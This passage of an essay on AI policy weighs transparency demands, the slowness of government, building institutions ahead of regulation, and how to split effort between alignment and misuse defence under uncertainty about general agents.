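Even transparency causes some disagreement. The joint essay argues that companies should reveal trends in AI's abilities, safety incidents and test results. Barak mentions a plan by the AI Futures Project that calls for total transparency about research, which conflicts with Byrnes's request that researchers keep potentially dangerous ideas private. Companies could satisfy most of these demands by publishing what their systems can do and how they have failed, without explaining how to build them.

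Slow government is a larger obstacle than disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly, and the burden falls mainly on those companies. They fear that a government that neglects resilience will eventually impose harsher restrictions that protect people less well.

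Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should start building institutions, sources of information and legal powers now, because this takes years, but should avoid heavy regulation for the time being. If an inspectorate takes four years to build and general agents arrive two years after the first warning, a government that waits for the warning will have its inspectorate two years too late. A government with new powers may use them before it has good reason to, so the laws that create those powers should also specify when officials may use them.

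### The cost of preparing for the wrong world

In the original example, if general agents arrive soon, putting everything into misuse defence removes 0.5 units of risk, which is 1.5 fewer than alignment would have removed. If AI stays narrow, putting everything into alignment removes 0.7 fewer units than misuse defence would have. With these figures, failing to prepare for general agents is about twice as bad as preparing for them unnecessarily.

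Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear whether it would raise or lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

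Someone who won't put a probability on either world can still limit the worst-case loss. Spending 68% of the effort on alignment and 32% on misuse defence keeps the loss to about 0.48 units in both worlds. But these figures depend on guesses about what each kind of work achieves, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason to distrust precise answers. Funders still have to choose, and a foundation that spends nothing on alignment is betting either that general agents are far away or that the research won't help.

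Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger when a policy restricts people. An unnecessary research grant wastes some money, but an unnecessary licensing law limits what people can build and may protect the largest companies from competition. They think a liberal government shouldn't impose such limits based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Yet some permissive choices, such as letting anyone download a dangerous model, are harder to undo than a licensing law.

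Different researchers can prepare for different scenarios. Someone who works at a leading AI company can influence the systems that will appear next year, and should probably concentrate on the possibility that general agents are close. A student who will start work in 2032 can do little about that possibility, and would do better to prepare for a world in which general agents still don't exist.
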